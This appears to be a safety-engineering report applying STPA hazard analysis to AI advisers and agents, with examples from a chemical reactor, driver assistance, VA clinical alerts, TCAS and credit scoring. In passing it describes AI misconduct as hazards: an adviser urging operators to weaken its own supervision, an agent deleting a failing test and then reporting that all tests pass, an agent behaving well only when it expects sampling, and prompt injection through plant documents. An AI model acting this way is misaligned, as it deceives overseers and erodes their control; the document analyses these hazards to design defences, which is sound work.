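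Separating the tasks fails altogether when the AI adviser gives instructions about its own supervision. The adviser might tell the operator to raise its alert temperature, turn off a second alarm or give it access to another part of the plant. It would then use the cooling loop to control the supervising loop. The safest remedy is probably to assign those decisions to someone who takes no instructions from the adviser.

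The supervising loop must also be fast enough. Carlucci and colleagues examined public descriptions of the safeguards around AI coding agents. They found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes and question whether that is adequate given how quickly the agents act. They also found a named controller with authority to expand where a model is used, but none with authority to cut it back. An "off switch" arrow on a diagram can hide both problems, so the analyst has to ask who can press the switch and whether that person would know in time that it was needed.

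### Shared control of a car

Driver assistance raises the same difficulty more acutely, because the driver and the system may be steering at the same time. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) analyses a highway assist system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. The driver switches it on and can override it at any time. The system requires the driver to keep light hand pressure on the wheel and may prompt the driver to intervene.

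STPA's usual convention would put a box labelled "the driver" at the top of the diagram. Monkhouse argues that this would misrepresent how control is shared. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, say that a human at the top suits supervision, perhaps in an industrial plant, but in a car the driver may share the lowest-level tasks with the automation. With some lane-keeping systems, the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel, and with some electronic steering, a computer mixes their inputs.

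Monkhouse's alternative orders the diagram by task. It has three levels:

- **Strategy:** planning the route and judging whether conditions suit the automation.
- **Manoeuvring:** following other vehicles, avoiding obstacles and working out who has right of way.
- **Control:** steering, accelerating and braking.

For each task, the analyst records who does it, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping it safe, which in each case may be the driver, the automation or both. The analyst then concentrates on the control actions that the driver and the automation share, and looks for tasks that conflict. For example, the automation may steer towards the centre of the lane while the driver steers out of it because the lane is about to end. In one scenario, the driver feels the wheel push back and doesn't steer far enough around an obstacle. That push is both a physical action on the car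 and a message to the driver, so the analyst can't treat it as advice alone.

A request for the driver to take over is closer to ordinary advice, and it needs many supporting requirements. Monkhouse counts at least 5 clauses in the regulation on automated lane keeping about the driver's availability and awareness, and 19 about handing over control. The analysis of that system adds requirements that messages make clear what the driver has to do next and that the handover take longer when conditions are poor.

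The evidence for the method is limited. Monkhouse hoped to show that it finds hazard causes that ordinary STPA misses, but the earlier study chosen for comparison differed too much in scope, and Monkhouse calls this part of the evaluation somewhat inconclusive. When engineers at the self-driving company Oxbotica each filled in the table of responsibilities for their own vehicle system, their answers differed, perhaps because the method was unclear or because they knew different things about the system. The disagreement was still worth finding, since a driver is unlikely to know who is monitoring a task if the designers don't agree on it.

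The three questions also apply to the chemical plant. The adviser might decide when the reactor needs cooling while the operator monitors that decision. The operator would then open the valve while the adviser monitors the result, and the operator would be responsible for safety in both tasks. If the adviser can only display text, the analyst can record all this in an ordinary STPA diagram with a loop for each task. If the adviser can later move the valve while the operator is also adjusting it, the two will share control much as they would in the car.

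## Who is responsible for advice that is followed?

In STPA, the operator remains responsible for acting on advice, whether the analyst models it as a control action or as feedback. If the analyst models it as a control action, the adviser also has responsibilities, and a person who can change what it recommends needs to own them. Otherwise, the operator may be the only person expected to catch the adviser's mistakes, and experiments suggest that skilled people often miss them.

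In STPA, analysts assign responsibilities before anything has gone wrong. Legal liability is a separate question. Courts usually decide it after a loss, by asking who breached a duty and who must pay. An analyst can give two people overlapping responsibilities without dividing blame between them.

STPA's developers separate the two questions. Thomas and colleagues state that their recommendations to the Department of Veterans Affairs are not about assigning fault to individuals. In a companion report for the same department, *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues argue that healthcare often puts reducing liability ahead of improving safety, and that this holds safety back. In their view, the best long-term protection against liability is having fewer adverse events.

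### From a constraint to a duty

Analysts derive responsibilities from a constraint by dividing the work of meeting it. In the aircraft brake example, one constraint is that the aircraft must slow at a set rate within a set time of touchdown. No component can do this alone. The wheel brakes must slow the wheels on command, and the Autobrake must apply the brakes at touchdown. The crew must decide when braking is needed, monitor it, and brake by hand if the unit malfunctions.

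The crew's last duty is to check on a machine, and the design gives them the fault indication and the separate way to brake that they need to do it.

In the chemical plant, the constraints are that the reactor must stay below 190 °C and that nobody may cool it below 150 °C. With the temperature rising by 2 °C a minute from 170 °C, an analyst might share out the work like this:

| | Advice as feedback | Advice as a command |
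|---|---|---|
| Operator | Decide whether the reactor needs cooling, and open the valve by minute 7 if it does | Carry out the instruction by minute 7, or refuse it and give the reason |
| Adviser | Report accurately, and in time, whether the reactor needs cooling | Advise cooling by minute 5 when the reactor needs it, and never below 150 °C |
| Plant management | Give the operator the means and the time to check the advice | Appoint someone to own the adviser's limits and change them when necessary |

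A careful analyst would probably want all six entries. The two models differ in which ones the analyst is likely to write down without prompting.

The duty to "report accurately" is harder to define for advice than for a measurement. An engineer can state a thermometer's error in degrees, but whether "Open the cooling valve" is good advice depends on the goal, the alternatives and how quickly the operator responds. At minute 6 the advice is correct in the sense that the valve should be open, but an operator who needs two minutes to respond will be too late. An analyst using the advice-as-feedback model can restate the recommendation as a testable claim, such as "Opening the valve within the next two minutes will keep the reactor below 190 °C," which is true at minute 5 but false at minute 6.

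In the advice-as-command model, the timing is already part of the adviser's constraints. But software can't be held accountable for breaking a constraint, and it won't detect that a new catalyst has made the 150 °C limit wrong. Leveson and colleagues define a safety management system as the allocation of responsibility, authority and accountability for safety, and the adviser's owner needs all three. A process engineer who must keep the limits correct, but needs the supplier's permission to change them, has only responsibility.

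### Can operators check the advice?

Analysts can test a duty to check advice in the same way as any other responsibility. An operator who must reject bad advice needs a mental model that includes whether the advice is right, and that requires information besides the advice itself. The operator also needs time to use that information and permission to reject the advice. If any of these is missing, the analyst has assigned a duty that the operator cannot carry out.

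Even with all of them, people miss a lot. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published a simulator study of pilots flying into icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but the two stalls call for roughly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. The study split 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 approaches. One group had no decision aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed what to do about it.

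Accurate information on either display helped the pilots. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots who had no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless designers can be sure the aid is perfectly reliable.

Sarter and Schroeder's study is good evidence about displays, though it had only nine pilots per group. It isn't evidence about how to draw the arrows in STPA, because it changed what the pilots saw, and redrawing "Open the cooling valve" as feedback doesn't change the operator's screen. If the plant's designers want the operator to diagnose the problem independently, the screen should probably show the temperature, its rate of rise and the time left first, and the recommendation afterwards.

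Radiologists have an advantage over those pilots because they can see the evidence themselves. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to about 46%. Experience helped, but even the experts misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

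Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a course in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a large language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. Because only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the 12-point difference.

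The comparison group in that trial received correct advice, so the result doesn't show that wrong advice is worse than none. The icing study does show this, at least for its pilots. All three experiments took place outside normal work, with frequent errors and no real patients or passengers. Real stakes might make people more careful. But a good adviser is wrong much less often than one time in four or five, so its users have less reason to stay alert.

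An analyst therefore can't use "the operator checks the advice" in place of a constraint on the adviser. The check may still be worth having as a second line of defence if the plant tests how well operators do it.

### Nine alerts in ten overridden

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the more obvious problem is the opposite one. Thomas and colleagues report that the department's decision support software produced 10 million alerts in 30 days and that clinicians overrode the vast majority. They give two figures, each with a caveat from the staff who supplied it:

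- **85.1%** of alerts overridden, across all agencies and all rules. A handful of rules contribute overwhelmingly to this number, and several of those concern business processes and not necessarily clinical care.
- **92%** overridden. This counts messages that only inform the clinician and have nothing but an "OK" button. Pressing the button registers as an override.

Nobody at the department has the job of calculating the rate for clinical alerts alone or fixing the rules that cause the most overrides.

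Thomas and colleagues then treat the figures as the rate of nuisance alerts, which are alerts that are false or need no action. The data don't fully support this, because a clinician may also override a correct and important alert out of habit, as happens in one of the team's own scenarios. Their concern still holds, because even if only half of the overridden alerts were nuisances, the rate would exceed 40%. They estimate that nuisance alerts measurably impair human performance above a rate of about 10%, and that somewhere above 10–30% the alerts are often worse than none.

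The rate at which people follow a message depends on how good it is, how busy they are and where the buttons are, so the 92% figure doesn't prove that alerts are mere information, nor do the mammography results prove that suggestions work as commands. If the department repaired its worst rules, clinicians would probably follow more of the remaining alerts, but the software would have no more authority over them than before. An analyst who chose the arrow by the override rate would have to redraw the diagram after every such repair.

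The logs are also a poor measure of whether clinicians follow advice. They count pressing "OK" as an override even when the message contained no request. To reach the next screen, clinicians often have to sign off on a task they cannot do, so the logs record acceptance even though nobody complied.

Refusals are more useful as feedback about the adviser, and the makers of TCAS used them this way. According to *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011), pilots did not follow most of the initial RAs that told them to reverse direction, for example to climb when they were already descending. Air traffic controllers found the ones that pilots did follow disruptive. Designers therefore changed the software to issue fewer of them. The designers learned from the refusals that something was wrong with the advice, but the refusals did not turn the RAs into feedback to the pilots.

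### The missing owner

The Department of Veterans Affairs had no equivalent of those designers. The health IT team writes the rules that clinical councils request, and the vendor, Oracle, supplies about a third of the total ready-made. But Thomas and colleagues found that once a rule was running, nobody owned it. Nobody had the job of:

- following changes in clinical guidelines that affect the rules
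- checking continuously that a rule was still clinically relevant
- measuring how often a rule gave false alerts or missed real problems
- looking for unintended consequences

In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, "super users" sometimes did part of this work, but informally and without clear documentation. Many other groups wrongly assumed that the health IT team was responsible for the whole catalogue.

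Suppose a guideline changes and an alert now recommends outdated treatment. The council that requested the rule behind the alert has requested so many rules that it may not know which ones depended on the old guideline. The department recorded the reason for the rule when approving it, but did not link that record to the live rule. The health IT team mostly learns of faults when clinicians submit tickets, and clinicians may see nothing to report because the alert works exactly as written. The team keeps detailed logs for only 30 days. It also receives no structured feedback from investigations of adverse events, even when a rule directly caused the event.

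Everyone in this chain could do their assigned work properly while the software kept giving bad advice. A clinician who followed that advice would be the last person involved, and might well be the only one an investigator asked to explain the decision.

Even an accurate rule can need an owner. One of the department's rules automatically updates the weight that clinicians use to calculate doses, using the patient's most recent measurement. Inpatient staff value it because providers often forget to enter a weight, but oncologists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. If the patient is weighed at a primary care visit, the rule changes the figure, and staff have to review the treatment plan again by hand even though the new weight is correct. Somebody has to decide whose needs the rule should serve, or whether oncology should have a different one, and neither the software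 nor an individual clinician can make that decision.

Thomas and colleagues recommend giving the rules a formal owner, in a role that survives reorganisations and staff turnover. The owner would watch for guideline changes, measure each rule's clinical effect and keep its rationale where others can find it. The general reason, according to Leveson and colleagues, is that ill-defined and diffused responsibility turns up repeatedly in accidents across industries. They want one person to have overall responsibility for safety and to report directly to whoever runs the organisation.

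Naming the health IT team as the owner would not be enough. Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules, or at least 1,000 each. If each rule needed an hour's review a year, the reviews would take up more than half of the team's working time.

This gap was easier to see because the team drew the software as a controller with the health IT team above it, which made it natural to ask who set the software's rules and what feedback they received. If an analyst had drawn the software only as a source of information below the clinician, the clinician would have appeared to be its supervisor. But a clinician can only override an alert for one patient and cannot change the rule. An analyst who models advice as feedback has to deliberately add whoever can change the rule to the diagram.

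### Three legal and regulatory lines

Regulators and courts have also had to separate advice from decisions, for their own purposes. The three examples here are useful because each relies on a different fact about the advice, though none defines a control action.

**Collision advisories.** The current US guidance for pilots is the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), a non-binding circular that covers TCAS and its successor. It describes resolution advisories (RAs) as "recommended" manoeuvres but, like the ICAO procedures, ranks them above air traffic control instructions. For the system to work, the crew must begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the system strengthens or reverses its advice.

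Crews may decline a resolution advisory (RA) if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. The FAA warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that caused the RA, that its height is hard to judge, and that it may be about to manoeuvre in response to its own RA. A crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

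A crew that responds to an RA does not hand its responsibility to the machine, since the circular also states that the system does not diminish the crew's responsibility or authority to ensure a safe flight. As under the rules in force at Überlingen, the air traffic controller is not responsible for separation while a crew carries out a reported RA. The controller becomes responsible again when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude or the crew reports that the manoeuvre is over and the approved separation is restored.

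This is a clear handover between two people, but the crew keeps full responsibility while following advice it may be unable to check. The FAA acknowledges that it may be impossible to tell in real time whether an RA reflects a valid threat. The arrangement is defensible only because others look after the quality of the advice. Manufacturers report algorithm problems to the FAA, and crews and airlines report unusual events.

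The FAA also warns that fear of later scrutiny can make crews reluctant to follow an RA. It says it will not start enforcement action solely because of a collision-avoidance event, provided that the equipment was working and the crew had met its training and clearance requirements. Liability and safety are separate questions, but fear of liability may change how crews act.

**Clinical software.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which decision support programs count as medical devices and so fall under its oversight. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form in January, sets out four criteria that a program must meet to stay outside that definition. Two of them concern the relationship between the advice and the clinician:

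- The program must support or inform the clinician's judgement, and must not be intended to "replace or direct" it. A ranked list of treatments can pass this test. A specific directive fails it, although the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.
- The clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it. For this, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the data and methods in plain language and that the program point out missing or unexpected inputs.

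A program for urgent decisions fails the second test because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA expects people under time pressure to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, so they may follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore avoid enforcement, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains subject to oversight.

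According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the FDA previously placed the limit on urgent decisions under the first of these two tests. The agency moved the limit but still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical. An STPA analyst can be more precise, because the deadlines in the UCAs show how many minutes are left for checking.

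The FDA guidance follows a sensible principle for assigning responsibilities, which is that the maker has to demonstrate more beforehand when the user can check less. It does not determine whether a doctor is at fault for following a program's advice.

**Credit scores.** The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for details of the data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

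That is very close to the advice-as-feedback model, and the court rejected it. EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The law prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and even then the person must have safeguards such as the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

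If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded that SCHUFA explain the scoring. The bank would have had to explain its own decision, but it generally doesn't know how the score was produced. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and closed this gap by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had the information.

An STPA analyst can't adopt this test as it stands, because STPA doesn't treat strong influence as control, and the ruling protects the person affected by a decision rather than describing who directs whom. But the analyst can use the question behind the test. If an operator nearly always follows an adviser and can't explain its advice, someone else should be responsible for explaining it, even if the diagram shows the advice as feedback.

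Applied to the reactor, the three tests lead to different enquiries:

| Borrowed from | What to ask about "Open the cooling valve" | Answer for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Does the advice outrank other instructions? | It depends on plant policy, so the policy has to be explicit |
| FDA | Can the operator review the basis for the advice before acting? | Not if it arrives at minute 5, which leaves time only to read and respond |
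| CJEU | Do operators draw on it so strongly that it settles the matter? | Only records of what operators did can show this |

Of the three questions, the FAA's is the closest to a question about the authority that STPA shows by height in the diagram. The other two help the analyst decide what the adviser's maker and owner must do, regardless of where the diagram places the adviser.

### Blamed or excused

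Suppose the adviser tells the operator to cool the reactor when it is already at 148 °C. The operator opens the valve, unreacted material builds up, and an hour later it all reacts at once.

If the diagram shows the advice as feedback, the operator is the only controller in it who touched the valve. A manager reading it after the accident could conclude that the operator made a bad decision based on one input among several. That would be unfair if the adviser and the temperature display used the same faulty thermometer, which read 172 °C, because the operator would have had nothing to check the advice against. STPA does not support the manager's conclusion, since a complete loss scenario has to explain why the information was wrong, but people often see the diagram without the scenarios.

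Treating advice as a command can lead to the opposite mistake. The operator, or the plant's lawyer, could argue that the operator only carried out the adviser's order. That would be too generous to the operator if a second, working thermometer on the same panel showed 148 °C and plant procedure required operators to compare the two. STPA doesn't support this excuse either, because opening the valve below 150 °C is still the operator's own UCA.

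Recording the adviser as the controller that gave the bad advice can also excuse the plant's managers. They may look no further and describe the accident as a software error, even though people chose to connect the adviser to a single thermometer and decided how often to test it.

More specific responsibilities would help prevent both misreadings, but changing the arrow would not. "The operator must exercise judgement" does not specify what the operator should do, and it makes it easy for an investigator to find the operator at fault. "The operator must refuse advice to cool the reactor if either thermometer reads below 150 °C" is a duty the operator can carry out in seconds and practise in training. It also obliges the plant to install the second thermometer, keep it independent of the adviser and accept the resulting refusals, including those that prove unnecessary.

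## How can free-text messages from an AI agent be analysed?

An analyst can list the few things an AI agent's message might do and check each for the four ways it could be unsafe. The analyst can't list every message, because an agent built on a language model can write any sentence. TCAS, by contrast, chooses from a fixed set of advisories, so Leveson could ask when "descend" or "increase rate of climb" would be dangerous.

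One sentence can also serve several purposes, and then no single arrow fits the whole message. Suppose the agent in the chemical plant writes, "Temperature is stable; bypass interlock 4." An interlock is an automatic device that blocks or forces an action when conditions become dangerous. Under the Handbook's tests, the description of the reactor looks like feedback, but the instruction to bypass the interlock is a control action if the agent has authority over the operator. If the agent could operate the bypass itself, it might also ask for approval by adding "OK to go ahead?"

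Classifying the agent as a whole doesn't solve this, because an agent whose makers call it advisory can still write "Bypass interlock 4." *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models that help to run heating and ventilation, for example, sorts systems by who decides. The levels range from a model that advises while a person decides to a model that issues safety-critical commands without human oversight, the riskiest level, at which the review found no deployments.

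### Where published analyses put the messages

In their June 2026 STPA of a coding agent inside an AI company, Carlucci and colleagues identify three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. Their UCA table covers seven control actions, but only two belong to the agent, writing code and executing shell commands. The table has no entry for the agent reporting progress, explaining a change or asking for permission. It does include the engineer's messages to the agent, as "chat commands", so chat messages count as control actions only when the engineer sends them. One UCA is that the engineer sends no command when the agent is not completing the task as specified.

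A companion analysis of the company's safeguards treats requests for approval similarly. If the agent issues a command that is not on a permitted list, the command goes into a queue for a person to approve or deny. Carlucci and colleagues record this queue as the reviewer's feedback channel. The agent's reports and requests therefore appear in their tables only as feedback.

Bad messages therefore have to be covered in the loss scenarios. The team used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, found them too detailed to work with, and had another copy of the model group them into about 30 general ones. Several of these could describe a bad message from the agent, because they cover feedback that is false, out of date or ambiguous, or that measures something close to what matters instead of the thing itself.

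Suppose the agent deletes a failing test and then reports, "All tests pass." An analyst would find this report when asking why the engineer did not step in, because misleading feedback is one possible reason. The closest constraint in the published analysis is that critical monitoring data must reach people in a form that has not been filtered or interpreted exclusively by automated components. The analysis has no constraint as specific as "The agent must not report that all tests pass after removing one." The broader constraint covers many more kinds of bad report, but it requires someone to read the unfiltered data.

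Barrett and colleagues go further in an example about an intelligence agency, where an AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any bomb threat to a human analyst. Both the agent and the analyst are inside the controlled process, so no arrow between controller and process represents the flag. All the UCAs belong to the people overseeing the system, who might, for example, take too long to withdraw an inadequate agent. Misleading information from the agent appears as a sensor problem. In one scenario, the agent predicts which of its decisions the overseers will sample and behaves well only on those.

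Both analyses are about whether people can keep control of an agent, so they concentrate on the overseers. They are less helpful to an analyst who wants to know what the agent must never tell an operator. The same is true of the hazard scenarios that SERC (2025), a US research centre for systems engineering, derived for generative AI. These scenarios include poor output that nobody detects and a user who relies on the system too much or too little.

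Other analysts have treated messages as actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists a program's request for a human check as a control action and gives it UCAs of all four types. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent sends emails by calling a tool, so emailing a person is an action, just as moving a meeting is. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and reveals the appointment to a colleague. To prevent harmful messages like this one, they require the agent to leave private information out of its emails unless the user authorises it. They also require it to promptly tell the other attendees about every change, so that no necessary message is missing.

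The best precedent for handling free text is *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), in which Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to draft STPA analyses. Several of the tool's control actions produce a kind of text, such as descriptions of hazards or reports that two models disagree. One hazard they found was a false report of total disagreement, which happened because the models had used different names for the same components. They could identify this hazard without listing every report the tool might write.

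### Splitting a message by function

Leveson and Thomas's advice to start with broad actions and add detail later also works for text. "The agent reports the reactor's state" is one abstract action, whatever words the agent uses. Five such functions should cover most of what an agent writes to an operator:

| Function | Example | What it could prompt the operator to do | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
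| Report | "Temperature is stable" | Bypass an interlock | Opening the cooling valve |
| Recommend | "I suggest bypassing interlock 4" | Bypass the interlock | Looking for another option |
| Instruct | "Bypass interlock 4" | Bypass the interlock | Asking the supervisor first |
| Request approval | "May I bypass interlock 4?" | Approve the bypass | Inspecting the interlock first |
| Reassure | "No need to check the second thermometer" | Carry on as before | Checking the thermometer |

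A report and a reassurance from the agent can look alike. The operator can check a report against an instrument, but a reassurance is the agent's judgement that the operator doesn't need to take a particular action.

The analysis then has four steps:

1. Draw each function in the control structure under its own name. Leveson and Thomas warn against vague labels such as "Command" or "Feedback", and "Chat" would be just as vague.
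2. Link each function to the operator actions it could prompt or prevent.
3. For each link, ask how the message could be unsafe in each of the four ways.
4. Turn each answer into a constraint on the agent.

Five functions and four relevant operator actions give 20 links and 80 questions. These totals stay the same however many sentences the agent can write. Many of the questions will have no useful answer.

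If analysts disagree about whether "You might want to bypass interlock 4" is a recommendation or an instruction, they can ask the questions for both.

Strictly, only control actions have UCAs, and a report to an operator is usually feedback. The analyst can follow the Veterans Affairs study and treat "display a report" as the agent's command to the screen, and the text on the screen as feedback to the operator. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the message only as feedback and use Thomas's checks, which cover much the same faults.

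### Working through "bypass interlock 4"

Suppose interlock 4 shuts off the reactor's feed when the temperature passes 180 °C. The operator may bypass the interlock so that a technician can test its sensor, but only while the feed is already off. "The operator bypasses interlock 4 while the feed is on" is therefore a UCA, whatever the agent writes. The hazard is again the reactor reaching 190 °C.

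The message contains a report and an instruction. It also contains an implied reassurance, because an operator could easily read "Temperature is stable" as the reason why the bypass is safe. The analyst might write these UCAs:

| Function | Way of being unsafe | The agent's UCA | Constraint on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Not provided | It does not report the rise while the reactor is above 170 °C and heating up | It must report the rise |
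| Report | Provided | It reports a stable temperature while the reactor is heating up | It must not report a stable temperature unless recent readings meet a written definition |
| Report | Lasts too long | It leaves "Temperature is stable" on the screen after the reactor starts heating up | It must withdraw the report when the readings no longer support it |
| Instruct | Not provided | It does not tell the operator to restore the interlock when the test is over and the feed is about to restart | It must tell the operator to restore the interlock before the feed restarts |
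| Instruct | Provided | It tells the operator to bypass the interlock while the feed is on | It must not instruct a bypass while the feed is on |
| Instruct | Wrong order | It tells the operator to restart the feed before telling them to restore the interlock | It must not instruct a restart until the interlock is back in service |
| Reassure | Provided | It presents a stable temperature as enough reason for a bypass while the feed is on | It must state that the feed has to be off |

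The analyst should also check whether an instruction includes the details an operator needs to carry it out, which correspond to the amount of braking in a Brake command. "Bypass interlock 4" gives the interlock's number but no end time, so an operator could follow it exactly and leave the interlock out of service overnight. The analyst can add a UCA for a bypass instruction that has no end time and is given when the feed is due to restart.

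The second constraint in the table needs a definition of "stable". Suppose the engineers define it as a change of less than 1 °C in five minutes. A reactor that heats up by 0.19 °C a minute meets this definition, since it gains only 0.95 °C in that time, but starting from 170 °C it would reach 190 °C in about an hour and three-quarters. A correct report of stability can therefore become dangerous if it stays on the screen.

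If the agent could operate the bypass itself, the analyst would also examine its requests for approval. The agent might bypass the interlock without asking, or ask without mentioning that the feed is on. It might also leave a request open for too long. Suppose it asks at 10:00, when the feed is off, and the operator clicks "Approve" at 10:20, after a colleague has restarted the feed. The approval is unsafe even though the request was reasonable when the agent wrote it.

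The analyst next explains how each UCA could occur. The agent might tell the operator to bypass the interlock while the feed is on because it mistook last week's work order for today's, or took the feed status from another reactor. An attacker might also have planted the instruction in a document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* warns that manuals, work orders and operators' own text can all carry such attacks. In the Handbook's method, analysts who cover security already consider how an adversary could inject or alter the information a controller receives.

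### What the method misses

The analyst will catch an omission only after thinking of the missing fact. For example, the message "Temperature is stable" may be true while one of the reactor's two thermometers is not working, which the operator would want to know before bypassing anything. The analyst can reduce this problem by working backwards from the operator's decision. A safe bypass depends on whether the feed is off, whether the other protection is working and whether the technician is ready, so the agent must state all three. The agent can still leave out a fact that nobody thought to list.

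Emphasis is harder to analyse. The agent could write, "Temperature is stable. Pressure is normal. Feed is off. Thermometer B reads 9 °C higher than thermometer A." If it put the last sentence first, the message would have the same facts and functions, but the operator would probably pay more attention to the disagreement. The four types of UCA don't distinguish between the two versions.

Effects can also build up over a conversation. Suppose the agent recommends raising interlock 4's trip temperature by 2 °C, with a plausible reason, on four separate days. The setting goes from 180 °C to 188 °C in small steps. An analyst can catch this because the Handbook allows the context of a UCA to include previous actions. The UCA would be "The agent recommends raising the trip temperature when earlier changes have already used up the safety margin."

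Growing trust is more difficult to include, since no particular message marks the moment when the operator stops checking. Carlucci and colleagues looked for gradual changes with a different technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can combine to cause harm. They describe two patterns that apply to an agent's text:

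- A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code tends to confirm what the agent meant to do, and doesn't judge the code independently. They expect this even of careful reviewers.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate until people use them as the standard for judging its later work.

The second pattern could occur in the plant if the agent writes the shift log and later reads it to decide what is normal. Carlucci and colleagues derived both patterns from public documents and have not confirmed that either occurs in practice.

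The method also does not measure how persuasive the wording is. Two recommendations with the same content would have the same UCAs, even if operators followed one far more often.

### Designing safer messages

Many of the constraints are easier to meet if the agent fills in a form. The reactor agent's message could become:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Reactor 170.2 °C, change of 0.3 °C in five minutes; feed off |
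| Evidence | Thermometers A and B, read at 10:02; feed valve position, read at 10:02 |
| Recommendation | Bypass interlock 4 for 10 minutes for the sensor test |
| Expires | 10:04 |
| Confirmation needed | Interlock status after the bypass and after the test |

If observations have their own field in the message, ordinary software can copy them straight from the instruments, so the language model can't misstate them. The plant can also show operators the observations before the recommendation, which may reduce the anchoring that Carlucci and colleagues describe. Sarter and Schroeder's icing study gives some support for this, since wrong information did more harm on a command display than on a status display.

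A fixed format also allows software to check a recommendation before the operator sees it. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for language-model agents that respond to faults in a simulated stirred-tank reactor. Software tests each proposed action against the plant's interlocks, its operating limits and a simulation. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time, a conventional safety system takes over. The agents found valid actions quickly enough for the simulated process. They acted on the plant rather than advising a person, but the same check could reject the recommendation "bypass interlock 4" while the feed is on.

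The benefit disappears if the form has a large box for comments. An agent could fill in every field correctly and then add, "This one is routine, so you can skip the checks." Designers should leave the box out or analyse its contents as free text.

**Stated evidence.** Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules for their tool, including some about giving evidence and confidence, not making things up and using measurable wording. On 20 adversarial prompts, the rules raised the mean safety score of the tool's output from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The result is encouraging, but it is for all 21 rules together, and the score measures the safety of the text, not what readers did with it.

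The evidence should be readings that the operator can look up. An agent's explanation of its own reasoning is less useful. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* describes a model that labelled faults almost perfectly but may have reasoned unreliably about their causes. An operator who judged that model by its correct labels could trust its explanations too much.

Forecasts also need an error range. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for operators who oversee the refuelling of hydrogen-powered ships. If hydrogen leaks, the system forecasts how the gas will spread and displays a map with confidence bounds, but it doesn't tell the operators what to do. A separate emergency shutdown, which uses no AI, closes the valves if the hydrogen concentration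 reaches about 4% in air, the level at which it can burn.

The forecasts were wrong by about 1.8 percentage points on average. The bounds matter because, when the forecast is 3%, the true concentration could easily be above 4%. Flehmig and colleagues report that the bounds were well calibrated, meaning that they reflected the real size of the errors. Their data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel. No operators took part, so it is still unknown whether people make better decisions with the map.

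**Expiry times.** *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which classifies ways of validating AI agents, treats freshness as an additional check alongside the hazards that STPA finds. STPA can cover part of freshness, because a message that outlasts the conditions it describes is an unsafe control action of the fourth type (stopped too soon or applied too long).

The reactor's timing sets an upper limit on the expiry time. Suppose the agent correctly reports that the temperature is stable at 170 °C, and the temperature then starts rising by 2 °C a minute. A new warning has to appear within five minutes, so the old report must expire by then. If the temperature rises by 3 °C a minute, the limit is 1 minute 40 seconds. The clock should start when the temperature is read, because the data may already be old when the agent writes the message. When a report expires, the screen should show "No current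 report" rather than go blank.

The inputs need expiry times too. The hydrogen system, for example, estimates the leak rate during the first ten seconds and uses that figure for the rest of the leak, assuming the rate stays roughly constant. If the hole grew, a forecast made a minute later would look new but depend on an old estimate.

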